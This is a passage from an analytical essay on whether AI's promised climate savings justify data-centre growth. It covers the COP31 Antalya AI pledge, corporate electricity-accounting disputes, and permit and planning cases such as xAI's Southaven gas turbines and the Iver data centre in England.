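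The EU emits a little over 3 Gt a year, so the comparison fits the lower part of BCG's range of 2.6 to 5.3 Gt. But that range is for the whole world. If AI cut the EU's own emissions by 5% to 10%, it would save roughly 0.16 to 0.32 Gt, the part EU policy can most directly affect.

The next figure Kroeber-Riel gave was €1.2 trillion, the amount generative AI could add to Europe's economy in ten years. Most of the measured emissions savings come from traditional AI, but a reader could easily conclude that one investment would bring both the savings and the growth.

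Google's roadmap *The AI Opportunity for Europe's Climate Goals* makes much the same requests as in 2023 and links to the report with BCG. It asks policymakers to create the conditions for AI, including a skilled workforce, to use AI for public climate priorities, and to guide sustainable deployment by "evolving electricity markets and driving infrastructure decarbonisation and AI transparency". Google buys a great deal of electricity, so it has a commercial interest in how those markets change. Still, the request for cleaner grids doesn't depend on the 5% to 10% estimate, because they would cut data centres' emissions even if the estimate were wrong.

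About five months later, Google made a different case to the EU. In a post calling for simpler rules, it complained that the EU had adopted only 11.2% of Mario Draghi's competitiveness recommendations after a year, and cited global competition and geopolitical pressure as reasons to hurry.

European governments have also justified more computing mostly on economic grounds. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, published the day after Google's roadmap, aims to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 called for a twentyfold increase in publicly controlled AI computing by 2030. The main justifications in both plans are growth and technological independence, with climate uses of AI as a supporting point.

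### Security and growth in Washington

In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered the US defence and energy departments to offer federal land for very large AI data centres. He justified the construction on grounds of national security and economic competitiveness. To get the land, developers would have to bring enough new clean power to match what their sites used. They could not have met that condition by promising that AI would reduce emissions later.

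That April, the House of Representatives' energy committee held a hearing called "Converting Energy into Intelligence". One witness, Eric Schmidt, had said six months earlier that he would rather bet on AI solving the climate problem than constrain AI. Schmidt (2025), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, told the committee that developers were already discussing data centres of up to 10 gigawatts, that future computing might need 100 times more energy, and that the United States was in a race with China that it had to win. He made no climate argument in the testimony.

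Many of the uses of AI that Schmidt listed in his testimony also appear in the climate case, including running power grids more efficiently and speeding up new energy sources, but he presented the benefit as secure and abundant energy. He wanted energy to become "so abundant that it is nearly free", and asked for new power lines, long-duration storage, advanced nuclear plants and a national fusion programme. Nearly free energy could cut emissions a great deal if it came from those sources, but it would raise them if it came from gas, because people would use more of it.

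Schmidt expected AI to advance fastest in mathematics and programming, which don't need real-world experiments, and to reach fields like physics later. By that reasoning, energy technology would be among the slower fields.

David Turk, Biden's former deputy energy secretary, appeared at the same hearing and agreed that the country should house as many AI data centres as possible. Turk, in *One Page Summary of David M. Turk Testimony*, asked Congress to:

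- keep the tax credits for new clean power plants, because repealing them would delay AI and cost the average household $140 to $220 a year
- speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines without weakening environmental protection
- make use of partnerships with companies, including on federal land

Turk argued for solar, wind and batteries because they could be built quickly. The government's energy statisticians expected renewables and storage to make up 93% of new US generating capacity in 2025, while gas turbines were in short supply. He mentioned carbon neutrality in passing, in a list with affordability, reliability and resilience. The clean-energy policies he asked for would probably have done more to cut emissions than anything in Schmidt's testimony, but he presented them as the cheapest and quickest way to win the AI race. Three months later, Congress cut back the tax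 credits for wind and solar.

President Trump's AI Action Plan, which followed in July 2025, promised to keep rejecting "radical climate dogma", and Trump revoked Biden's order the same day. The administration kept the plan to build on federal land but dropped the requirement for clean power. It favoured power plants that can run on demand, including nuclear and geothermal as well as gas and coal.

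Biden had already argued from security and growth, so these did not exactly replace the climate claim in Washington. The larger change was the loss of the clean-power condition. An argument from national security at least doesn't rely on promised savings, so it isn't open to the objection that they are imaginary. It amounts to saying that AI's emissions are tolerable, which leaves open whether developers could power the same data centres more cleanly.

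### The Antalya pledge

The claim has lasted longer in climate diplomacy, though the official texts make it cautiously. Governments at COP28 backed a UN initiative to use AI for climate action in developing countries. COP29 produced a declaration on green digital technology, and COP30 in Belém, Brazil, produced a programme for putting climate technology to use. COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* cites all three.

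Türkiye, the host of COP31, released the pledge on 27 October 2026 and launched it on 16 November with the International Telecommunication Union. The signatories declare an ambition "to make AI part of the climate solution" and commit to four actions:

1. Power and build AI infrastructure sustainably, for example by increasing the share that runs on "zero- and low-emission energy" and by allocating the cost of grid upgrades appropriately.
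2. Design, manage or buy AI responsibly, for example by following international environmental standards and reusing hardware.
3. Support the assessment and reporting of AI's environmental impacts.
4. Strengthen funding and technical infrastructure for climate uses of AI, particularly in developing countries.

The pledge includes no estimate of the emissions AI could save and no claim that those savings exceed AI's own emissions. It also keeps cleaner power and climate applications as separate actions, so a company can't present one as a substitute for the other.

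Its main weakness is that it commits signatories to very little. The actions are voluntary and "create no new obligations", and signatories can ignore the examples given for each. Governments can choose further commitments in an annex, but the strongest is to "progressively require" zero- and low-emission power for AI infrastructure, with no deadline. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for much more in June, when he urged AI companies to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030.

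A signatory can follow the pledge's first example by increasing its share of clean power and still burn more fossil fuel. Renewables supply 27% of data centres' electricity worldwide and nuclear plants 15%, according to IEA figures in eNCA's *UN climate chief warns of AI 'double-edged sword' at COP31* (2026). An operator with that mix that uses 10 TWh a year gets 5.8 TWh from other sources, nearly all of them fossil. If it doubles its consumption and raises its clean share from 42% to 60%, those other sources supply 8 TWh, an increase of 38%.

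Some descriptions of the pledge make it sound firmer than its text. ITU (2026) announced that signatories "commit to measurable actions" and that annual tracking until 2030 would ensure accountability. The text invites signatories to take stock of their *collective* progress at each yearly conference, starting with COP32 in 2027, so a company could do nothing and still belong to a group that reports progress. The research organisation World Resources Institute (WRI) responded to the draft by calling for accountability for individual companies in *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026).

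### Who signed, and what they were told

The COP31 AI pledge opened with 80 endorsements and 271 commitments, according to Global Issues' *COP31 enters decisive week as climate talks face political test* (2026). A day later, bdnews24's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026) reported 90 endorsements. Only nine or ten were from countries, depending on the report. South Korea signed, but the United States, China and the EU did not.

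Alibaba was the only large technology company to sign the pledge. Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon did not sign. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, did sign, but an association's signature on a voluntary text commits its members to very little. ITU will keep the pledge open until COP32, so more signatories may join.

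Amazon declined to comment on the pledge and pointed to its own target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity (emissions per unit of electricity) by 65% between 2019 and 2030. Amazon could meet this target and still emit more from electricity than in 2019 if it used over 2.9 times as much electricity (1 ÷ 0.35). It also repeated its commitment to reach net-zero emissions by 2040, which covers total emissions.

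At the launch, UN climate chief Simon Stiell addressed the net-benefit claim directly: "Claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now" (quoted in Borenstein and McDermott, 2026, *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*). He also criticised developers who build gas plants at their own sites to get around grid limits, according to The Indian Awaaz's *COP31* (2026).

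Stiell's sentence is too strong as a general principle. People often accept some harm now for a larger benefit later. Building a wind farm, for example, causes emissions before the farm prevents any. In the same speech, Stiell said that AI's benefits "must outweigh its growing costs", and future savings could count towards those benefits. But his warning does apply to the claim as companies usually make it, because nobody has promised to deliver the savings they offer, and most of those savings don't depend on the new data centres.

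Other people at or around the conference stated the claim more confidently than it is worded in the pledge. Al Gore, the former US vice president, told the Associated Press that by 2030 "we will see" emissions fall by 6% to 9% because of advanced AI, and attributed this to Nicholas Stern. The percentages roughly match the paper by Stern and colleagues, but that paper estimates what AI could save in 2035. Gore gave a date five years earlier and presented the possible saving as certain, much as people stated BCG's figure with more certainty as they repeated it. But he doesn't use the claim to excuse dirty power, since he also thinks data centres must run on carbon-free energy.

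Caleb Max, president of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, an American trade group, said AI would solve data centres' energy problems and "unlock numerous currently unknown advances" that address climate change. Like Altman, he did not say when this would happen.

Türkiye also launched an AI-Enabled Cleantech Initiative alongside the pledge, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 pushes industrial electrification, responsible AI as climate priorities* (2026). Ahead of the conference, Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026) announced protests in many European countries to demand an immediate moratorium on large data centres. The group's Jill McArdle called the pledge a "distraction" that could give technology companies "a green stamp". Few of those companies have signed, so it has had little of that effect so far.

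### What companies ask for on gas

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a version of the discovery claim in a 2024 essay, predicting that AI would improve technologies such as clean energy and carbon removal. In July 2025, according to Joshi, Anthropic also suggested that the US government set an explicit target for building gas power, with design work on the plants to begin by the end of 2026.

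Anthropic has since given practical reasons for using gas. In its commitments to communities near its data centres, it describes gas as quick to bring online, able to follow changes in demand, and "abundant in the places we're considering". Joshi adds that in its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic dismisses renewables as too expensive, while warning investors that gas prices can swing and that climate change may raise its costs.

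Joshi calculates that the company's planned data centres could emit nearly 20 Mt a year. Emitting that much would take about 6.5 GW of data centres running entirely on gas, on the IEA's assumptions. The figure should be read as an upper estimate, because it is projected from plans and Joshi's estimate for Anthropic's generators was probably too high. But the practical case for gas does not show that these sites would save emissions.

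Google has been more open about the conflict between its climate aims and its growth. Brandt wrote in 2026 that reaching the company's climate goals "is getting harder" because of AI's energy demand. Google still promotes AI's climate benefits, most recently in the April 2026 paper by Vahdat and colleagues.

### The fight over electricity accounting

Large technology companies have openly disagreed about how strict the rules for claiming clean power should be. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's existing rules for market-based emissions, a company can match its electricity use with clean power over a whole year. In October 2025 the Protocol proposed *hourly matching*, which would require the clean power to be generated in the same hour as the company uses electricity, and on a grid that could deliver it.

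The change would make a large difference to a data centre that runs day and night. Suppose a site uses 100 megawatt-hours every hour, or 2,400 a day, and its owner buys the output of a solar farm that generates 300 megawatt-hours in each of eight sunny hours, also 2,400 a day:

| Method | Clean power counted (MWh a day) | Reported emissions at 367 g per kWh (tonnes a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual matching | 2,400 | 0 |
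| Hourly matching | 8 × 100 = 800 | 1,600 MWh × 0.367 = 587 |

To report zero under the hourly method, the owner would need batteries, or contracts with plants that run at night.

Google has supported the stricter approach, hourly accounting, since 2020, when it set a goal of running on carbon-free power in every hour by 2030. An hourly rule would also benefit Google by costing it less than its competitors, because it matches how Google already buys power.

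Amazon and Meta have argued against making hourly matching compulsory. They helped to found the Emissions First Partnership, a group of companies that prefer to count the tonnes of CO2 a clean-power purchase avoids, wherever the plant is. Their reasoning has some force, because solar power that displaces coal avoids more than twice as much CO2 as solar power that displaces gas, and a buyer who must stay on the local grid may miss the larger reduction. The companies also worry that a strict rule would discourage smaller buyers from signing any contract.

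Avoided emissions depend on an estimate of what emissions would have been otherwise. A company that used this method for its own electricity would introduce the same uncertainty into its emissions inventory as there is in the savings it claims for its products.

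## Whether promised climate benefits count in permits and planning decisions

A company decides how to present avoided emissions in its own reports, but when it applies to build a data centre, or generators to power one, a public body decides which effects count. The law mostly directs that body to consider the effects of the site itself.

### What an American air permit tests

In the United States, a large new gas plant needs an air permit under the Clean Air Act, usually from a state regulator. The civil rights organisation NAACP is suing Elon Musk's company xAI over gas turbines in Mississippi, and the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) sets out the main steps for areas that meet national air-quality standards:

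1. The applicant works out how much the plant could emit in a year. A plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, is a major source.
2. The applicant shows by modelling that the plant won't push the local air over national limits.
3. The regulator sets emission limits based on the best available pollution controls.
4. The public gets a chance to comment.

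The regulator considers greenhouse gases at step 3 if the plant already needs a permit for other pollutants and would add at least 75,000 tons of CO2e a year. In a permit document for a power company, Alabama's regulator, ADEM (2026), calculated an increase of 2.15 million tons, nearly 29 times that threshold. When a plant meets both conditions, the regulator has to consider how it could emit less, but the review has no place to count emissions that customers might avoid by using the electricity. Mississippi's standards, in the Mississippi Administrative Code's *Application Review*, also concern the plant, including whether it would break air-quality rules or release harmful amounts of toxic gas.

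ADEM's figure is a *net* increase, so the company may subtract cuts from closing or cleaning up other equipment at the same plant, if those cuts are enforceable and happen at around the same time. In areas with dirty air, a new plant must also obtain *emissions offsets*, which are cuts in the same pollutant at other sources, usually nearby. Offsets must also be enforceable, and cuts that the law already required don't count. A forecast that factories somewhere will adopt AI would not meet most of these conditions.

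A more open provision applies in areas that breach a national standard, where the applicant has to show that the plant's benefits significantly outweigh its environmental and social costs. A developer could cite AI's climate benefits, but would have to persuade the regulator that they count as benefits of that plant. The provision doesn't apply to xAI's turbines in Mississippi, because their county meets the standards.

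### Federal reviews after *Seven County*

Some projects also need a federal environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The act applies when a federal agency funds a project, approves it or provides the land, so many private data centres never go through this review. The agency has to study the project's environmental effects, but can still approve it if they are harmful.

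In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed what a federal environmental review has to cover, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Opponents argued that the board should have studied the effects of the extra drilling and of refining the oil. The Court held that an agency need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, and that judges should largely defer to the agency on how far its review should extend.

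The same reasoning applies to AI's climate benefits. If an oil well is a separate project from the railway that serves it, then a cement works that installs an AI controller is a separate project from a data centre. The link is, if anything, weaker for AI, because the railway's main purpose was to carry oil, whereas a data centre may never do any work for a cement works.

But the ruling allows agencies to leave such effects out without requiring them to. The railway board counted the line's economic benefits and decided that they outweighed the environmental harm. An agency could try something similar with AI by counting downstream emissions savings and omitting downstream harms, such as cheaper oil production. It is unclear whether a court would accept this. In 2014 a federal judge in Colorado ruled against the approval of a coal-mine expansion, partly because officials had put a dollar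 value on its benefits but said they couldn't put one on its emissions. That decision is a good argument against one-sided accounting, though agencies have more latitude now.

President Trump's July 2025 order on data-centre permits should mean fewer detailed reviews of any kind. It covers data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, along with the equipment they depend on, including gas turbines and coal plants. It tells agencies to look for *categorical exclusions*, which exempt whole classes of project from detailed review, and to presume that federal funding of less than half a project's cost doesn't trigger NEPA. It also tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to change its rules to speed up permits. A developer can qualify by committing to spend $500 million, without promising any climate benefit. However, a president can't repeal the Clean Air Act by order, and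 the NAACP is using that law against xAI.

### xAI's turbines in Southaven

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, runs a data centre called Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, to power its chatbot Grok. The electricity comes from gas turbines in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi.

On 25 July 2025, xAI emailed Mississippi's environmental regulator, MDEQ, about using portable turbines during construction, and the regulator replied four days later. MDEQ's *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025) treats the turbines as "mobile", because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary", because each would be there for less than twelve months. On that basis they needed no permit. By December xAI had installed 27, totalling at least 495 megawatts. If they ran non-stop at the IEA's emission rate for on-site gas, they would emit about 2.2 million tonnes of CO2 a year.

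xAI also applied for a permit for 41 permanent turbines, and the state's permit board approved it unanimously on 10 March 2026. Three weeks earlier, everyone who spoke at a public hearing in Southaven had opposed it, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*. The plant could emit more than 6 million US tons of greenhouse gases a year (about 5.4 Mt), by xAI's own figures in Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. That is a ceiling rather than a forecast, since reaching it would take about 1.2 GW of turbines running around the clock.

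The permit does limit the pollution that neighbours breathe. xAI has to fit control equipment and show by modelling that the air will stay within legal limits. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, by Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP, lists pollutants from the 27 temporary turbines that could total about 2,400 tons a year, mostly nitrogen oxides. Floodlight puts harmful pollutants from the 41 permanent turbines at over 1,300 tons. If the two figures cover the same pollutants, the permanent plant would emit less than a quarter as much per megawatt. The controls do little to reduce CO2 emissions, which depend on how much gas the turbines burn.

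xAI's representative, Brent Mayo, told the board that the permit would "unlock the power needed for the next era of AI innovation" and bring growth, jobs and technology leadership to Mississippi. When the NAACP sued in April over the 27 temporary turbines, the company's supporters argued along similar lines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) calls Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security" and describes how it helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Mississippi's governor cited about $20 billion of investment in a letter to the court, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

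On 19 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused the government's request to end the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi, and on 30 October she refused xAI's own motion to dismiss it (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She held that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules Mississippi has adopted, and that the state regulator's opinion doesn't bind the court. The NAACP wants the turbines shut down until they have permits, and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

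Even if xAI could prove that Grok had saved 10 Mt of emissions elsewhere, that would not affect whether a turbine on a trailer needs a permit. At most it could affect the remedy, since judges consider the public interest before ordering a shutdown. Residents who have brought a separate nuisance case reject this kind of argument altogether. In a filing quoted in MLex's *Mississippi residents' defends US claims over xAI data center plant* (2026), they call job creation, "the supposed benefits of artificial intelligence" and national security a sideshow.

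### A data centre at Iver, and promises nobody had to keep

English planning law gives officials more freedom to consider promised benefits. They can take into account any "material consideration", such as jobs or a shortage of data centres, and decide how much weight to give each one.

The developer Greystoke wants to build a 90-megawatt data centre on a former landfill site in the green belt at Iver, west of London. The UK government's *Recovered appeal* (2025) describes two buildings with up to 72,000 square metres of floor space. If the site drew 70% of its maximum power from a grid that emits 125 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, roughly Britain's average in 2024, it would cause about 69,000 tonnes of CO2 emissions a year. The permanent plant at Southaven has about 14 times the power capacity of the Iver site and could emit nearly 80 times as much.

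Buckinghamshire Council refused two applications from Greystoke to build a data centre on green-belt land, and a minister dismissed an appeal against the first refusal. A new government then took over the appeal against the second and granted permission in July 2025. It judged that the economic need for a data centre outweighed the loss of green-belt land, according to the Maidenhead Advertiser (2025). In England, a project likely to have significant environmental effects must have an environmental impact assessment (EIA) before it gets permission. Officials had decided that this project didn't need one, partly because Greystoke's energy and sustainability statements described measures to limit the harm.

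Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, took the government to court, and in January 2026 the government conceded. Computer Weekly's *UK government ‘blindly accepted’ Iver datacentre environmental assurances, it is claimed* quotes the government's letter, in which it admitted a "serious logical error". Officials had skipped the environmental impact assessment because of the promised measures, but the permission didn't oblige Greystoke to carry all of them out. City AM's *Court ruling tests Britain’s £1bn data centre power plans* adds that the permission relied on the assumption that low-carbon power could be arranged later.

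The campaigners' barrister described the concession more broadly than the letter does. He told the court that the government had failed to fully consider how the site's electricity use would affect the climate, according to *Government concedes it wrongly granted planning permission for Iver data centre* (Parke, 2026). The letter faults the government only for relying on unsecured promises, so a permission that secured them might have survived.

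Greystoke contested the case until April, when it accepted that the measures had to be made binding through a contract with the council, according to Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026). The measures include commitments on renewable energy, according to Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* (2026). Both groups call this a precedent, but a developer's concession doesn't bind other courts as a judgment would. Gowling WLG's *Government concedes Buckinghamshire data centre judicial review* calls the government's retreat procedural and sees no change of policy on data centres, but still advises that large schemes need legally secured mitigation. In June 2026 ministers approved another very large data centre, near Slough, because of unmet need.

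The arguments at Iver were all about the site's own power supply. But the net-benefit claim could meet only with great difficulty the principle that a promise can't justify a decision unless somebody has to keep it. Greystoke can sign a contract to buy renewable power, but not on behalf of the factories, hauliers and grid operators that would have to deliver AI's savings.

In *Finch* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that the environmental impact assessment (EIA) for an oil well must include the emissions from burning the oil, because it was practically certain that someone would burn it. The judges contrasted oil with steel, which has so many possible uses that nobody could estimate their effects when a company applies to build a steelworks. Computing is much more like steel, so by that reasoning an English EIA would leave out both the savings and the emissions that users of a data centre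 might cause.

### Ireland's conditions for a grid connection

Irish authorities have gone further than American or English ones in making a data centre's approval depend on where its power comes from. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and by then the grid operator had largely stopped offering them new connections around Dublin.

In August 2024 South Dublin County Council refused Google permission for another data centre at its Grange Castle site. Its reasons included insufficient grid capacity and a lack of significant on-site renewable power. It also said Google hadn't made clear what clean power it would buy in Ireland. Google tells governments that AI can cut emissions around the world, but these objections were about the proposed site and its electricity supply.

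Ireland's energy regulator set rules for large new data centres in December 2025. Each one must provide generators or batteries that match its demand, on site or nearby, and make them available to the electricity market. After a transition of up to six years, it must also meet at least 80% of its annual consumption with additional renewable power generated in Ireland.

For a site that can draw 100 megawatts and uses 70% of that on average, the sum is:

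- Consumption: 100 MW × 8,760 hours × 70% = 613,000 MWh a year
- Renewable power required: 613,000 × 80% = 491,000 MWh a year
- Wind capacity at a 30% load factor: 491,000 ÷ (8,760 × 30%) = 187 MW

A regulator can check whether 187 megawatts of new turbines exist. But the rule lets the required generators burn gas, and a site could run for years before the wind farms have to be ready. Because renewable generation only has to match the site's electricity use over a year, the site can also use fossil power on calm days.

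### Why applicants rarely make the climate argument

In both Southaven and Iver, the main arguments for approval were economic or military. These are only two cases, but there is good reason to expect the same elsewhere, since applicants base their arguments on what the law counts. Developers may therefore believe that AI has a net climate benefit and still not mention it, because the claim is of little use to them in these decisions.

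Many developers also couldn't say what their computers will be used for. xAI's supporters defended the Southaven turbines by describing what Grok does, but according to Joshi, Anthropic has been renting capacity at SpaceX's Memphis facility since May 2026. A permit lasts much longer than most computing contracts, so a climate benefit that depends on today's customer could end when that customer leaves.

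The claim comes up more often in public debate. The Aula Fellowship's *Climate Claims in Data Center Politics*, a reference sheet for people involved in local disputes, lists twelve common arguments for data centres, including that AI "will save the world faster than it exacerbates problems". Its reply is that you can't clean a pool at one end while polluting it at the other. That is a poor answer for CO2, because CO2 mixes throughout the atmosphere and a large enough cut in one place makes up for emissions in another. A better reply is that nobody has shown that the cut will happen, or that it requires the data centre.

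### Moratoriums

By March 2026 at least six US states (Maryland, Georgia, New York, Oklahoma, Vermont and Virginia) were considering moratoriums on building data centres. Denver's mayor had already imposed a similar pause, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a national one. Schmidt (2026) gives this list in *Eric Schmidt*, a Fortune commentary, and attributes the opposition mainly to electricity bills. He proposes putting data centres beside their own power plants so that households don't pay for them.

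Southaven shows the risks of that proposal. A dedicated plant may protect people from higher bills, but its neighbours get the noise and fumes, and a gas-fired one emits more than the average grid. Schmidt also has an interest in the idea, because he chairs Bolt, an energy and data-centre company.

Climate is more prominent in the British campaign. Global Action Plan and the residents' association at Iver want a moratorium until the government works out how many data centres the country needs and how they would affect the environment. Foxglove warns that the very large data centres in the planning system would double Britain's electricity use. That assumes developers will build all of them, which is as unlikely in Britain as it is in Texas.

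Campaigners also want each developer to prove that its site won't increase the UK's total emissions. A developer might respond with a consultant's estimate of how much AI will cut emissions across the economy, and planning officers would have to decide whether to believe it. To prevent this, the rule would have to accept only reductions that are already enforceable, as American air permits do.

A moratorium prevents emissions from new sites while it lasts, unless the developer builds somewhere with a dirtier grid. It stops clean projects as well as gas-powered ones, whereas regulators can use permit conditions to treat the two differently.

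### Conditions that make a developer commit

| Condition | What it secures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New clean supply | Clean power plants to match the site's demand | Officials have to judge whether the plants would have been built anyway |
| Hourly matching | Clean power at the times the site uses it | Needs storage or power at night, which costs more |
| Flexible demand | Lower use when the grid is short of power | The site may switch to diesel or gas generators |
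| Limits on generator hours | Less fuel burned on site | Does nothing about emissions from grid power |
| Public reporting | Figures that outsiders can check | Doesn't cut emissions by itself |

Limiting generator hours can cut emissions the most at a site like Southaven. On the IEA's assumptions, a 1 GW data centre that runs on gas all year emits about 3.1 million tonnes of CO2. If its permit allowed the generators to run for only 100 hours a year, they would emit about 35,000 tonnes. The developer would need another source of power for the rest of the year, so this works only where the grid has spare capacity or clean power plants are ready.

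Flexible demand can help to create that room. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could take 76 GW of new demand without major expansion if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, with the cuts made at the busiest times. That is equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. The 76 GW is a modelled potential, like the estimates of AI's savings, and does not account for bottlenecks on local power lines. But a grid operator can require these cuts in a connection agreement and check whether the site made them.

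Developers will object to the cost, but some already pay at least three times the price of the cheapest grid power for on-site power from less reliable turbines. For a 1 GW site drawing 70% of its maximum power, the difference is $740 million to $980 million a year. A company willing to pay that much to start early can probably afford some premium for clean power, though it won't always be able to get a wind farm or a grid connection in time.

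Neither case suggests that a permit has to take years, though delay is a fair concern. In Southaven, state officials sent the EPA a first draft on 22 December 2025 and asked for comments by 6 January, according to emails in Our Tupelo's *State board approves xAI permit, Southaven community left with dread* (2026). The board approved the permit 78 days after that draft. At Iver, Greystoke took nine months after its approval to reach a binding contract that it could have offered at the start. Many projects are late for other reasons. Schmidt cites an analysis in which US developers planned about 16 GW of capacity for 2026, but only about 5 GW of generation was under construction.

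None of the conditions in the table tests whether AI reduces emissions elsewhere. If a developer wanted credit for those reductions, a council could ask it to guarantee an amount. Suppose the developer promises to save 1 Mt a year, and an independent auditor checks the savings against an agreed baseline. The developer pays $84, the price from Ye and colleagues' model, for each tonne of shortfall. If the auditor found only a tenth of the promised savings, the developer would owe $75.6 million for that year.
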